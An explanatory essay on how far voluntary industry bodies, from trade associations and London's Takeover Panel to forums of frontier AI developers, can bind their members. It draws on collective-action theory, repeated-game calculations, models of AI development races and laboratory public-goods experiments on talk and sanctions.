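# How far voluntary industry bodies can bind their member firms, from trade associations to forums of AI developers

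## What self-regulatory bodies are and what makes a rule binding

A self-regulatory body is an organisation that an industry's firms run or fund and that sets rules for their conduct. Such bodies rate video games, hear complaints about advertisements and write safety standards for toys. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 such schemes for an intergovernmental committee on consumer policy, lists firms' usual motives: improving their reputation with customers, getting rivals to meet the same standard, and heading off a law that would cost them more. Usually no law requires a firm to join, and a member that dislikes a rule can leave. It is therefore an open question how far such a body can hold its members to a rule, especially when they compete directly. The same question applies to the shared promises that the companies building the most capable AI systems have made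 since 2023 about how they test their models and when they release them.

### Types of body

A trade association represents the firms of one industry and sometimes sets them a code of practice. One example is the Direct Marketing Association, for American companies that sell by post and telephone. Trade associations are meta-organisations, a term Ahrne and Brunsson introduced in *Organizations and meta-organizations* (2005) for organisations whose members are themselves organisations, each with its own management, money and aims. Berkowitz's *A Society of Meta-Organizations* lists the International Whaling Commission, whose members are states, as another example.

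Membership of a meta-organisation is normally voluntary, and because the body depends heavily on its members, it tends to have weak authority over them. Garaudel (2025), in *Membership in meta-organizations between organizational membership and inter-organizational relationship*, distinguishes three reasons for joining: services, representation before outsiders such as governments, and coordination with other members. Shared rules are a form of coordination, but a firm may have joined only for the lobbying, in which case the body can mainly threaten to withdraw access to that.

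A standards body writes technical specifications that firms may adopt. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards are voluntary. A government can later make such a standard compulsory. The American toy industry wrote a safety standard in 1976, and according to the OECD the US Consumer Product Safety Commission made it mandatory in 2012.

A statutory self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body with legal power to discipline firms, and it is supervised by a public agency. In the United States, for example, FINRA regulates stockbrokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA.

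The loosest arrangement is a one-off joint pledge, in which several firms sign the same text without setting up a membership body to administer it. Six technology companies did this with the accord they signed at the White House in September 2026. *Resurrecting Organization*, by Apelt, Besio and colleagues, summarises a scheme by Ahrne, Brunsson and Seidl in which organisation has five elements: membership, rules, hierarchies, monitoring and sanctions. An arrangement with only one or a few of these is a "partial organisation". A pledge typically has rules but few or none of the other elements.

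### Senses of "binding"

People call a rule binding for different reasons. Its wording may be so definite that anyone can tell whether a member has broken it. It may create a legal obligation, which a court or public agency can enforce. Or members may obey it, whatever its wording or legal status.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) draws similar distinctions for agreements between states. It describes each agreement by its obligation (whether it creates a legal duty), its precision (how far the wording narrows reasonable interpretation) and its delegation (how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply it). The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not legally binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but most of its commitments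 were so general that they amounted to exhortation. The definition deliberately leaves out compliance so that researchers can study whether law-like rules produce more of it.

Definite wording does not guarantee an effect on behaviour either. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour. A limit of 55 would not slow them, but a sign reading "drive slowly" would bring them down to 40 if they took it to mean ten below their usual speed. They treat this as the exception, because they think vague wording in most rules lets people interpret the rule in their own favour.

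Firms can have a legally binding contract and still rarely use the law to enforce it. Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* reported in 1963 that businessmen seldom used legal sanctions to adjust their dealings or settle disputes. Bozovic and Hadfield sum up his findings by saying that a contract mostly stayed in the drawer once the legal department had drafted it. A party could have sued, but Macaulay judged legal sanctions often unnecessary and sometimes harmful. He called the study preliminary. It also concerns firms that trade with each other, which have a reason to stay on good terms that direct rivals may lack.

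London's takeover code was the opposite case. It expressly disclaimed the force of law, but firms in the market could hardly ignore it. The Panel on Takeovers and Mergers began to police company takeovers in 1968 and had no statutory powers. The English Court of Appeal described in full how it worked in *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987). The Panel had about twelve members, appointed by associations of bankers, insurers, accountants and others, and it had no contract with the firms it oversaw. Yet the Stock Exchange's own rules treated any breach that the Panel found as misconduct. The Exchange could expel a member for it, and the member could not reopen the Panel's findings in those proceedings. Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, concluded that a body with no legal authority exercised "immense power de facto". His judgment is good evidence that the means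 of enforcement existed, but it does not record how often firms complied.

The Takeover Code was in use before it had statutory force. Interim regulations gave it statutory effect for some bids from 20 May 2006, as the Takeover Panel's *RS 2005/5* (2006) explains, and the law firm Ogier dates the Panel's statutory powers over all offers to 6 April 2007.

Donaldson also remarked that "self-regulation" is ambiguous. It can mean that people keep to stated principles because they think it right or in their own long-term interest. It can also mean that a group uses its collective power to force its members, and others, to comply with a code it has devised, as the Panel did. A body that firms join by choice may force its members or only encourage them, and its founding documents can look much the same in either case. The difference is in the binding force of its rules. A rule has binding force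 to the degree that it changes what a member does when the member would rather do something else, and the 55-mile limit in the driving example has none.

### Five questions to ask of a rule

The binding force of a rule depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What exactly does a member owe? The verb is often the place to look. The International Monetary Fund's articles require governments only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, an example from Abbott and colleagues, and it is very hard to show that a government failed to endeavour.

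2. Who checks? The member itself may do it, or its rivals, the body's staff or an outsider. Where no third party has the authority, the members decide for themselves what a vague rule means.

3. What does a breach cost? A sanction is any cost that the body or its other members impose for a breach, such as publicity, a fine, suspension or expulsion.

4. What does leaving cost? Exit ends a member's duties under the rules, so a member will put up with a sanction only while that is cheaper than walking out. Someone who rejected the takeover code risked losing the use of Britain's securities markets. A firm that drops a joint pledge may lose nothing beyond some goodwill.

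5. Who outside the body backs the rule? In the United States the advertising industry's National Advertising Division refers advertisers that ignore its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission, a public agency, which may then act against them.

According to the OECD, a scheme's success depends on how strong its commitments are, how well members keep them, the consequences for members that don't, and how much of the industry takes part. A body may bind every member and still fail if too many companies stay outside it. In 1985 the Direct Marketing Association began to keep a list of people who did not want sales calls, but it could sanction only its own members. The US government found the scheme ineffective and brought in a regulation with civil penalties.

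### An AI rule as an example

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. A frontier developer, also called a lab, is a company that trains models at or near the current limit of capability. Industry usage can be a little wider. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that such companies support, also admits firms that can deploy frontier models at scale, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

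A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. For instance, it might require tighter security once tests suggest that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A testing commitment is a promise to run stated evaluations, or let outsiders run them, before or after a model's release. A release commitment is a promise to delay, limit or withhold a model unless stated conditions are met. A developer that has made only a testing commitment can still release a model after an alarming result without breaking its promise.

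Release dates matter because a developer earns little or nothing from customers on a new model before releasing it. Until then, the developer bears the cost of the chips, electricity and staff used in training, and customers who want something better can sign with a rival. Suppose a new model would be the best on the market for ten weeks before a competitor overtook it. If its developer alone delays release by two weeks, it loses a fifth of that lead. If every developer delays by two weeks, the gaps between their releases stay the same, and each loses much less.

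Suppose an association of AI developers adopts the rule "test every model for two weeks before release". The rule gives a specific number but leaves its other terms undefined. "Every model" may or may not include a minor update to a product already on sale. "Test" could mean that specialists spend two weeks trying to get weapons instructions out of the model, or that a script that finishes in an afternoon is rerun until the time is up. The two weeks might start with the finished model or with an earlier version that engineers are still changing. A trial with fifty chosen customers might or might not count as a release. The rule also requires only testing and sets no consequence for a bad result. A developer that already tests for three weeks can comply without changing anything.

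Compliance with a testing rule is hard to check. A model's release date is public, but only the developer knows when testing began and what it involved, unless the association's staff or an outside tester can see the records and use the model. Members could inspect one another, but they would then have to show unreleased models to their competitors.

A member of an association that requires fourteen days of testing might hear of a rival's launch and stop after five, gaining nine days of sales. If the association responds with a private letter, the member loses almost nothing. If it publishes the finding, a hospital or bank choosing a supplier might care. To deter the member, a fine would have to exceed what the nine days are worth, and by a wide margin if the association is likely to miss the breach.

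The member could also avoid the rule by resigning the day before a launch. Abbott and colleagues point out that many treaties allow withdrawal only after a notice period. If the association required three months' notice, the rule would still cover the launch that the member was in a hurry to make. Members would have a further reason to stay if the association gave them something they could not easily get elsewhere, such as early warning of attacks on their systems.

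Outside backing might come, for example, from a government that buys only from developers that have passed the association's check, or from an insurer that makes the two-week period a condition of cover. Without outside backing, the association can rely only on its own sanctions and its members' wish to stay in.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theory can show under what conditions a firm gains by complying, but not how often those conditions hold. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a single feature, such as a fine, but the subjects are usually volunteers playing for small sums. Statistical studies compare members with non-members in real industries, but the firms that joined may already have been different. Case histories show how a body came to discipline a member or failed to, but much depends on who picked the cases. The OECD's 23 case studies leave out areas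 where self-regulation had not been effective, and most of them had no independent evaluation. Statutes and judgments establish who could enforce a rule. The founding texts of the AI bodies show what members owe, and audits show what developers then did, but this record covers only a few years.

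## Theory of when a member firm gains by complying

### Collective action

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people or firms with a shared interest will not act together to pursue it unless their group is quite small, or unless coercion or "some other special device" makes them. He was disputing the common view that a shared interest is enough. The political scientist Ostrom notes that his argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

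The difficulty is that firms can free-ride, benefiting from others' compliance without paying for their own. Suppose that careful testing costs a firm 3 and, by improving the industry's reputation, adds 12 to the industry's total profits, which the firms share in proportion to their sales. In an industry of ten equal firms, each gets back 1.2 from its own testing, so it loses 1.8 by testing, regardless of what the other nine do. Yet if all ten test, each gains 12 and pays 3, which leaves it 9 better off than if none did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the structure of Olson's argument as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does best by not cooperating, although all of them would be better off if everyone cooperated.

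The result changes if the group is small or one member is very large. With three equal firms, each gets back 4 from its own testing, which is enough to make testing worthwhile. In an industry of ten, a firm with 40 per cent of sales gets back 4.8 and will test even if nobody else does. Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group in which some members gain enough to act even if the others do not. Potoski and Prakash (2013) use the term in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, to explain why the firms with most to lose from a bad industry reputation led the founding of programmes in chemicals and forestry.

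The small-group exception might not apply to frontier AI developers, even though there are only a few of them. In the example, a firm that skips testing saves only the testing cost of 3. A developer that skips testing also reaches the market sooner and takes customers from those that comply, so even two firms can face the dilemma.

### Associations that depend on their members

An association could supply the coercion, but it gets its resources from the firms it would have to coerce. Ahrne and Brunsson pointed out that most theories of organisation assume the members are individual people, and argued that meta-organisations, whose members are organisations, need a somewhat different theory. Their theory deals with how such bodies form, survive and change, and how conflicts arise inside them. They wrote a book on the subject, *Meta-organizations* (2008).

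An association that depends on its members can lose a lot by disciplining them. Suppose ten developers fund an association, and the largest pays 30 per cent of the budget and lends most of the engineers who write the tests. If the association expels that developer, it loses the money, the engineers and much of its claim to speak for the industry. The developer keeps its own lawyers, lobbyists and customers, and the rule no longer covers its models. Direct orders carry a similar risk, because a large member that openly ignores one shows the others that they can do the same. Publishing a standard and letting members adopt it is safer. Associations also have reason to seek consensus, since a firm that has agreed to a rule is less likely to resign over it, but this lets any member hold out for weaker wording.

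Later writers have questioned how much of this follows from the kind of members alone. *Critique on and development of meta organisation theory* finds that Ahrne and Brunsson's claims do not match their definition, which refers only to who the members are. It argues that meta-organisations differ from other organisations in further ways. Berkowitz (2026), in *The Conceptual Specificities of the Society of Meta-Organizations*, objects to treating meta-organisations like organisations of individuals, or as networks or institutions that nobody decided to create.

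Some meta-organisations have authority over their members. Various financial associations appointed the members of London's Takeover Panel, which could in effect put a firm out of the securities markets. Potoski and Prakash list trade associations in chemicals, forestry and skiing that require their members to take part in an environmental programme. Some bodies also make decisions without unanimity. ISO, the international standards body, adopts a standard if two-thirds of the members that worked on it and three-quarters of all voting members approve. The Panel's case suggests that when a body controls something its members cannot do without, they cannot leave, even though the body could manage without any one of them.

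### Clubs and shared reputation

The benefit that a voluntary programme most often controls is its own reputation. Economists use "club good" for a benefit that only members can enjoy and that one member's use does not diminish for the others, such as an uncrowded golf course. Potoski and Prakash apply the idea to a programme's label. Customers, lenders and regulators often cannot see how a firm behaves, and have reason to doubt its own account because a firm can quietly change its policy. A club's rules are harder to change, so its label is more believable. Members bear the cost of following the rules and in return get a reputation that non-members lack.

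Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, treat joining and complying as separate decisions. If a club's label is worth 10 a year to a member and the required precautions cost 3, joining and complying yields 7, which is better than staying out. But a member that joins and takes no precautions gets the full 10 unless the club catches and expels it. If that happens with probability q, cheating yields 10(1 − q) on average, so complying is better only if q is above 0.3. A club therefore needs enforcement as well as standards. Potoski and Prakash name three means of enforcement, which they call "swords": outside audits, publication of results, and sanctions. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares the rules of more than 400 programmes, likewise concludes that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk even where the standards are strong.

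Strict standards raise the value of the label but put some firms off joining. A lax programme suffers from adverse selection, attracting the firms with the worst conduct because they gain most from its good name. More members make the label better known, but once every firm has it, it no longer distinguishes any of them. The American green-building scheme LEED avoids this problem by awarding grades from Certified to Platinum.

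Members and customers also have to trust the club not to change the terms. Customers may suspect it of diluting its standard once it has earned a reputation, and Potoski and Prakash think they are particularly suspicious of industry associations. Firms worry that the sponsor will tighten the rules after they have bought equipment that is useful only under the programme, when leaving would be expensive. High exit costs make a rule more binding for existing members, but they may deter cautious firms from joining.

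The arrangement fails if nobody rewards membership. Customers can free-ride too, by leaving others to pay extra for a responsible product. Potoski and Prakash observe that mass markets for green goods had mostly failed to develop despite encouraging polls, and that organic food did better because buyers expected it to benefit their own health. By the same reasoning, a bank might pay more for an AI model that tests show to be reliable, because the model's errors would hurt the bank itself. It has much less reason to pay for tests that reduce the risk of a biological attack, since everyone shares that benefit.

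Firms sometimes shirk for reasons other than profit. Small ones may lack the staff or knowledge to comply, in which case training would do more good than a fine. Some sociologists expect members of an industry to make one another comply through shared norms, without much monitoring. Potoski and Prakash treat whether norms are enough as an empirical question.

An industry's reputation differs from a club label because non-members share it too. If the public cannot tell one chemical company from another, an explosion at one plant harms them all. Every firm then has a reason to want the others to take care, which is why some associations make their programmes compulsory for members and try to recruit the whole industry. Shared reputation gives a firm less reason to take care itself, so firms can vote for a rule that each would still prefer to break. For example, if a precaution reduces the expected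 losses of ten equal firms by a total of 10, the firm that pays for it saves only 1, unless the accident would hit that firm harder than the rest.

### Repeated dealings

Members of an association repeatedly choose whether to follow its rules, for instance at every product launch, and a firm that breaks a rule may later lose the other members' cooperation. Game theorists use a standard calculation to determine when that risk is large enough to make complying worthwhile.

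Let C be a member's profit per period while everyone complies. Let D be its profit in the period in which it alone breaks the rule, and P its profit per period after the others have found out and stopped complying too. D is larger than C, which is larger than P. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is what one unit of profit next period is worth to the firm today. It is lower for a firm that is short of cash or doubts that the arrangement will last.

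If the member always complies, its profits are worth

C + dC + d²C + … = C/(1 − d).

If it breaks the rule now, they are worth

D + dP + d²P + … = D + dP/(1 − d).

Complying is at least as good when C/(1 − d) ≥ D + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives C ≥ (1 − d)D + dP, and rearranging gives

d ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The table shows the result for three cases, all with C = 10 and P = 6. In the middle row, the association imposes a fine that costs the member 4 on average, for example a fine of 8 that it collects half the time. In the last column, the others take two periods to find out instead of one, so the firm earns D twice and the threshold becomes the square root of the earlier figure.

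| Case | D | Lowest d, one period to find out | Lowest d, two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 18 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| With an expected fine of 4 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Race in which the first mover takes most | 40 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

A firm that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a d of about 0.91 if a period is a year. It would comply in all three cases if the others found out within a year, though only just in the race. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that the arrangement collapses for an unrelated reason, d falls to 0.86 and the firm would break the rule in the race. Fines also help less in the race, where the expected fine would have to be 26, or more than two and a half periods' profit from complying, to bring the threshold down to 0.50.

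The calculation assumes that rivals always learn of a breach. This is a strong assumption for a rule about testing, because only the developer knows what it did before release. If rivals have an even chance of finding out in each period, and the firm keeps cheating until they do, the threshold in the ordinary case rises from 0.67 to 0.80.

It also assumes that the other firms carry out their threat to abandon the rule after a breach. Doing so would cut their own profits from 10 to 6, and every firm would gain by forgiving the breach and starting again. A firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking the rule. Laboratory experiments can test whether people carry out penalties that reduce their own earnings.

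The arrangement must also have no known end date. If members knew which period was the last, they would break the rule then, because they would have nothing left to lose. Expecting that, they would break it in the period before, and so on back to the start.

Finally, the firms are identical and their profits stay the same from one period to the next. These assumptions fit toy makers better than AI developers. If a breach gave a developer a lasting lead, so that it went on earning 10 or more after the others stopped complying, it would not comply however patient it was.

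Even when d is high enough, compliance is only one possible outcome. If every member expects the rest to cheat, each does best by cheating too, so the association has to persuade members that the others will keep the rule.

### Models of AI races

Some models have only one round. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

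Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams, so the team gains x × se/μ. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by x/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that safety level, or full safety if the figure is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety.

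Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when all the teams know one another's capabilities, because the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. With the same values (μ = 1, e = 1), the chance of disaster is then 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models firms that can react to each other. They wrote the paper after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities. In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to top speed, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits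 for good. They can race at top speed or "pace", which means keeping level with safety research.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh sum up in one number, the effective hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), a firm always gains by breaking away, so no promise to pace would hold. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between these thresholds, firms may settle into either racing or pacing.

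In one of their examples, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.0 and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level, each firm's future profits are worth 0.40 when both pace and about 0.34 when both race. But a firm slightly ahead gets 0.3396 by slowing down alone and 0.3448 by continuing to race, so it races. A voluntary agreement looks most useful in this case, because it could move both firms to the outcome they prefer. The threat of racing forever after any breach then keeps them there, as in the repeated game.

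Rivals may see only the models a firm has released, so a longer delay between developing a model and releasing it lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing can therefore break down if the delay is too long. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can learn how close the competition is but cannot respond to a breach. For an association, the two results together favour an outside tester who reports whether each member followed the rule without disclosing how capable its unreleased models are. That would work for a testing rule, but less well for a limit on capability itself.

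The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about lost profits. They would find it easier to pace themselves if they also counted the harm to everyone else. The model assumes the size of the danger is known, but real firms disagree about it. A developer that thinks the risk is small will believe it is in the range where no agreement holds, whatever the true risk is.

In some models, only the careless firm bears the danger. In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances 1.5 steps a round if it develops unsafely and 1 step if it develops safely. Unsafe development also earns more in every round whatever the rival does, but it raises the company's chance of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) combines an experiment on such a race with a model of how strategies spread. In the model, competition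 can favour players who switch to unsafe development depending on how the race goes. The paper concludes that fear of falling behind matters as well as appetite for risk, and recommends reducing competitive pressure.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people may overestimate the prize for winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the repeated game, a smaller prize lowers D, and cooperation is much easier to sustain when D is 18 than when it is 40. But a firm acts on the prize it expects, so the argument helps an association only if its members believe it.

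Many of the models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this as a limitation, along with its assumption that both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate. More players would probably increase the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, and adding teams usually increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model as well.

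### Rules that rivals write for themselves

Members usually write an association's rules, and direct rivals may prefer a rule that demands less of them than they would do anyway under competition. In *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, Schinkel and Spiegel (2017) analysed this for products that customers value more if the maker behaves responsibly, such as chicken raised in better conditions. In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest in responsibility and then how much to produce. The main analysis covers what the firms would agree to if any agreement could be enforced by contract. In an appendix, they use a repeated version of the model to study when firms would keep to such an agreement without outside enforcement.

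When the firms agree on responsibility but still compete on output, they invest less in responsibility than they would with no agreement. A more responsible product wins some of its customers from the rival, and firms that maximise joint profit take into account this loss, which a firm deciding alone would ignore. Suppose product similarity is γ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cost factor for investment is r = 1, and the gap between customers' basic willingness to pay and production cost is A = 100. Each firm then invests 74 under full competition, 47 if the two agree only on responsibility, and 50 if they agree on everything. They invest most, 100, if they fix output together and compete on responsibility, because responsibility is then the only way left to compete. *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare* extends the analysis to investments that also change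 the cost of making each unit, and agreements on sustainability still reduce investment.

Shared reputation can reverse this result. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, a fraction s of each firm's investment can also benefit its rival, for example because customers hear that the industry has improved but don't know which firm is responsible. When s exceeds γ/2, one firm's investment increases the other's sales, and firms that decide together invest more than firms that decide alone. If half the benefit spills over and the other numbers stay the same, each firm invests 85 when deciding alone and 171 under an agreement.

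If this carries over to AI, an association that competition law allows to set safety rules would tend to set them too low where safety helps a developer win customers from its rivals. It would do better at setting precautions against accidents that would turn the public against every developer.

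## Laboratory experiments on groups that enforce their own rules

In the repeated-game model, a member complies because it expects the others to punish a breach, even though punishing lowers their own profits. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by having volunteers, mostly students, play simple games for money. The experimenter decides whether the players can talk, what they can see of one another's choices, and whether they can fine each other.

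### The two games

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a project that benefits everyone. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the player who contributed it gets back only 0.4. Each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the others end with 24.

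In a common-pool resource game, the players take from something they share, such as a fishery. Suppose four fishers have ten working days each. A day ashore earns a fixed wage, and a day at sea earns 40 − X more than that wage, where X is the total number of days the four spend fishing. If each fishes five days, X is 20 and each gains 5 × 20 = 100. If one fishes all ten days and the rest keep to five, that fisher gains 150 and the others gain 75 each. When each does the best they can given what the others do, they all fish eight days and gain only 64 each. If they all fish ten days, they gain nothing.

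Careful testing of AI models is like contributing to the public goods game if it improves the whole industry's reputation. If each careless launch uses up some of the public's tolerance, launching carelessly is more like taking fish from the shared fishery.

### Talk and fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, used a common-pool game to test talk alone, fines alone, and a single discussion followed by fines. Ostrom's review *Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) gives the design and results of this series of experiments. Eight people played together for 20 to 30 rounds. In each round, each player had either 10 or 25 tokens to put into a safe market paying 5 cents a token or into the common pool. If the pool held X tokens, it paid out 23X − 0.25X² cents, which players shared in proportion to what they had put in. Purely self-interested players would put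 in 8 tokens each, or 64 in total, but the group would earn most with a total of 36. In the 10-token game, each player would earn 66 cents per round with 64 tokens in the pool and 91 cents with 36.

When players could neither talk to nor fine each other, those with 10 tokens got 37 per cent of the largest possible gain from the pool, about what would be expected from self-interested players. Those with 25 tokens got −3 per cent, so they would have done slightly better not to use the pool.

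The experimenters then let players sit together and talk before each further round. Players with 10 tokens got close to 100 per cent of the possible gain and broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions, although game theory predicts that talking will make no difference when players choose in private and nobody can enforce a promise. They saw only the group's total, so they knew when somebody had cheated but not who. They scolded the culprit anyway ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and the culprit often went back to the agreed amount.

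Talk worked less well when players had 25 tokens and could gain more by cheating, so the experimenters used this version to test fines. They now showed players everyone's individual choices and let them pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. In a last variant, players from earlier experiments met to decide whether to have fines and how large to make them.

| Arrangement (25 tokens each) | Share of possible gain | Share after cost of fines | Broken agreements |
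|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | | |
| Talk before every round | 62% | | 13% |
| Fines only | 39% | gains wiped out | |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% | |
| Group agreed its own plan and fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |
| Group met but agreed no such plan | 56% | | 42% |

The figure of 90 per cent comes from Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). Fines helped most in groups that had also talked. Without talk, players fined each other so much that they were no better off. The last two rows are less certain because there were only six groups, and the four that adopted a plan may have been more willing to cooperate from the start. The comparison between talk with fines and fines alone doesn't depend on which groups chose to adopt a plan.

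Researchers at Arizona State and Indiana universities, including Ostrom, later ran a version in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. The main result was that communication worked better than penalties (news report, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems*, 2010).

A rule imposed from outside can work less well than letting people talk if compliance is rarely checked. Ostrom describes an experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis with people from ten villages who depended on shared natural resources. Players in five villages could talk to each other, while in the other five the experimenters announced a limit on time spent in the forest, set at the level best for the group. They inspected each player with a probability of 1 in 16 per round and penalised anyone over the limit, but didn't tell the other players. Players under this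 rule took more from the forest than those who could talk and had no rule. An association that audits a few members each year and keeps the results private would have a similar arrangement.

### Penalties without talk

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, removed most of the selfish reasons for punishing. Their 112 students played the four-player public goods game above without talking, with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, for ten periods with penalties and ten without. Some stayed in the same group throughout ("partners"), and the computer reshuffled the others every period ("strangers"). After each period with penalties, players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could assign them penalty points. Each point cut the target's income for that period by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost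 30.

If each of the other three members assigns one point to the free rider who ended with 44 tokens, the free rider is left with 30.8, slightly less than the 32 that contributing would have earned. If only two of them do so, the free rider keeps 35.2 and still gains by not contributing. Each punisher would therefore prefer to leave the expense to the other two, which makes enforcement itself a public good. An association can avoid this problem by collecting fees in advance to pay for inspectors, provided that its members agree to fund them.

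The students punished free riders heavily. In the partner groups, someone who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points, and so lost about two-thirds of that period's income. Contributions changed accordingly:

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
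| Partners, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The last period with penalties matters most for the theory. In that period, 82.5 per cent of the partners contributed all 20 tokens. Everyone knew when the game would end, so selfish players should have contributed nothing from the start and punished nobody. The students seem to have punished partly from anger, and potential free riders expected it. Firms whose managers felt the same way could sustain a rule even where the repeated-game condition fails.

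Without penalties, contributions fell steadily, as they usually do in this game. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but slightly less than the others. Cooperation can therefore break down even if nobody is entirely selfish. Members of an association might each try to test slightly less than the average member, which would lower the average with every launch.

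### Choosing a group with sanctions

In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach divided 84 people into seven groups of twelve and had them play 30 rounds of a public goods game. Before each round, each person chose whether to play a version with sanctions or one without. In the version with sanctions, a player could spend a token to take three tokens from another player or to give another player one.

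At first only 37 per cent of players chose the game with sanctions, and they earned less than the rest. By the last round 93 per cent had chosen it. These players contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while the few who remained in the game without sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

Seven groups is a small sample, so Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). The replication met all their criteria for success in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, only 64 per cent chose sanctions in the last round. In Oxford and Warsaw, players with sanctions earned more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

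In every laboratory, players with sanctions earned less at first than players without them. In Zurich, they averaged 39.3 tokens a round before round 5, against 43.8 for the others, and 49.6 against 42.5 after round 5. In Valencia, they did not earn more until after round 10. A new association may similarly cost its members more than it brings them at first, and firms can leave before that changes.

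The design also made sanctions easier to sustain than they would be in many industries, because players who chose the game without sanctions got nothing from the contributions made in the other one. The same is true of a label that only members can use, but firms outside the body still benefit from a reputation that the whole industry shares.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl studied voluntary sanctioning bodies in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). Players first said whether they would join such a body, and those willing to then decided whether to set it up. The body punished members who contributed less than everything they had, but it had no power over outsiders, who still shared the benefits.

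With the numbers used earlier, members of a two-player body would end with 16 tokens each, less than the 20 they get without it. Members of a three-player body would end with 24 each, and the outsider with 44. Purely self-interested players would accept the three-player body because its members still gain. In the experiment, players often set up bodies, which raised both contributions and earnings, but they were mostly unwilling to do so unless everyone had joined. If AI developers behaved the same way, one capable rival staying out might lead them to reject a rule that would benefit all its members.

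### Penalties against those who cooperate

People sometimes penalize the players who contribute most. In Ostrom's fining experiments, some players fined those who took little from the pool, apparently because they suspected these players of imposing earlier fines. Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments also punished some people for contributing more than average, though much less than they punished free riders.

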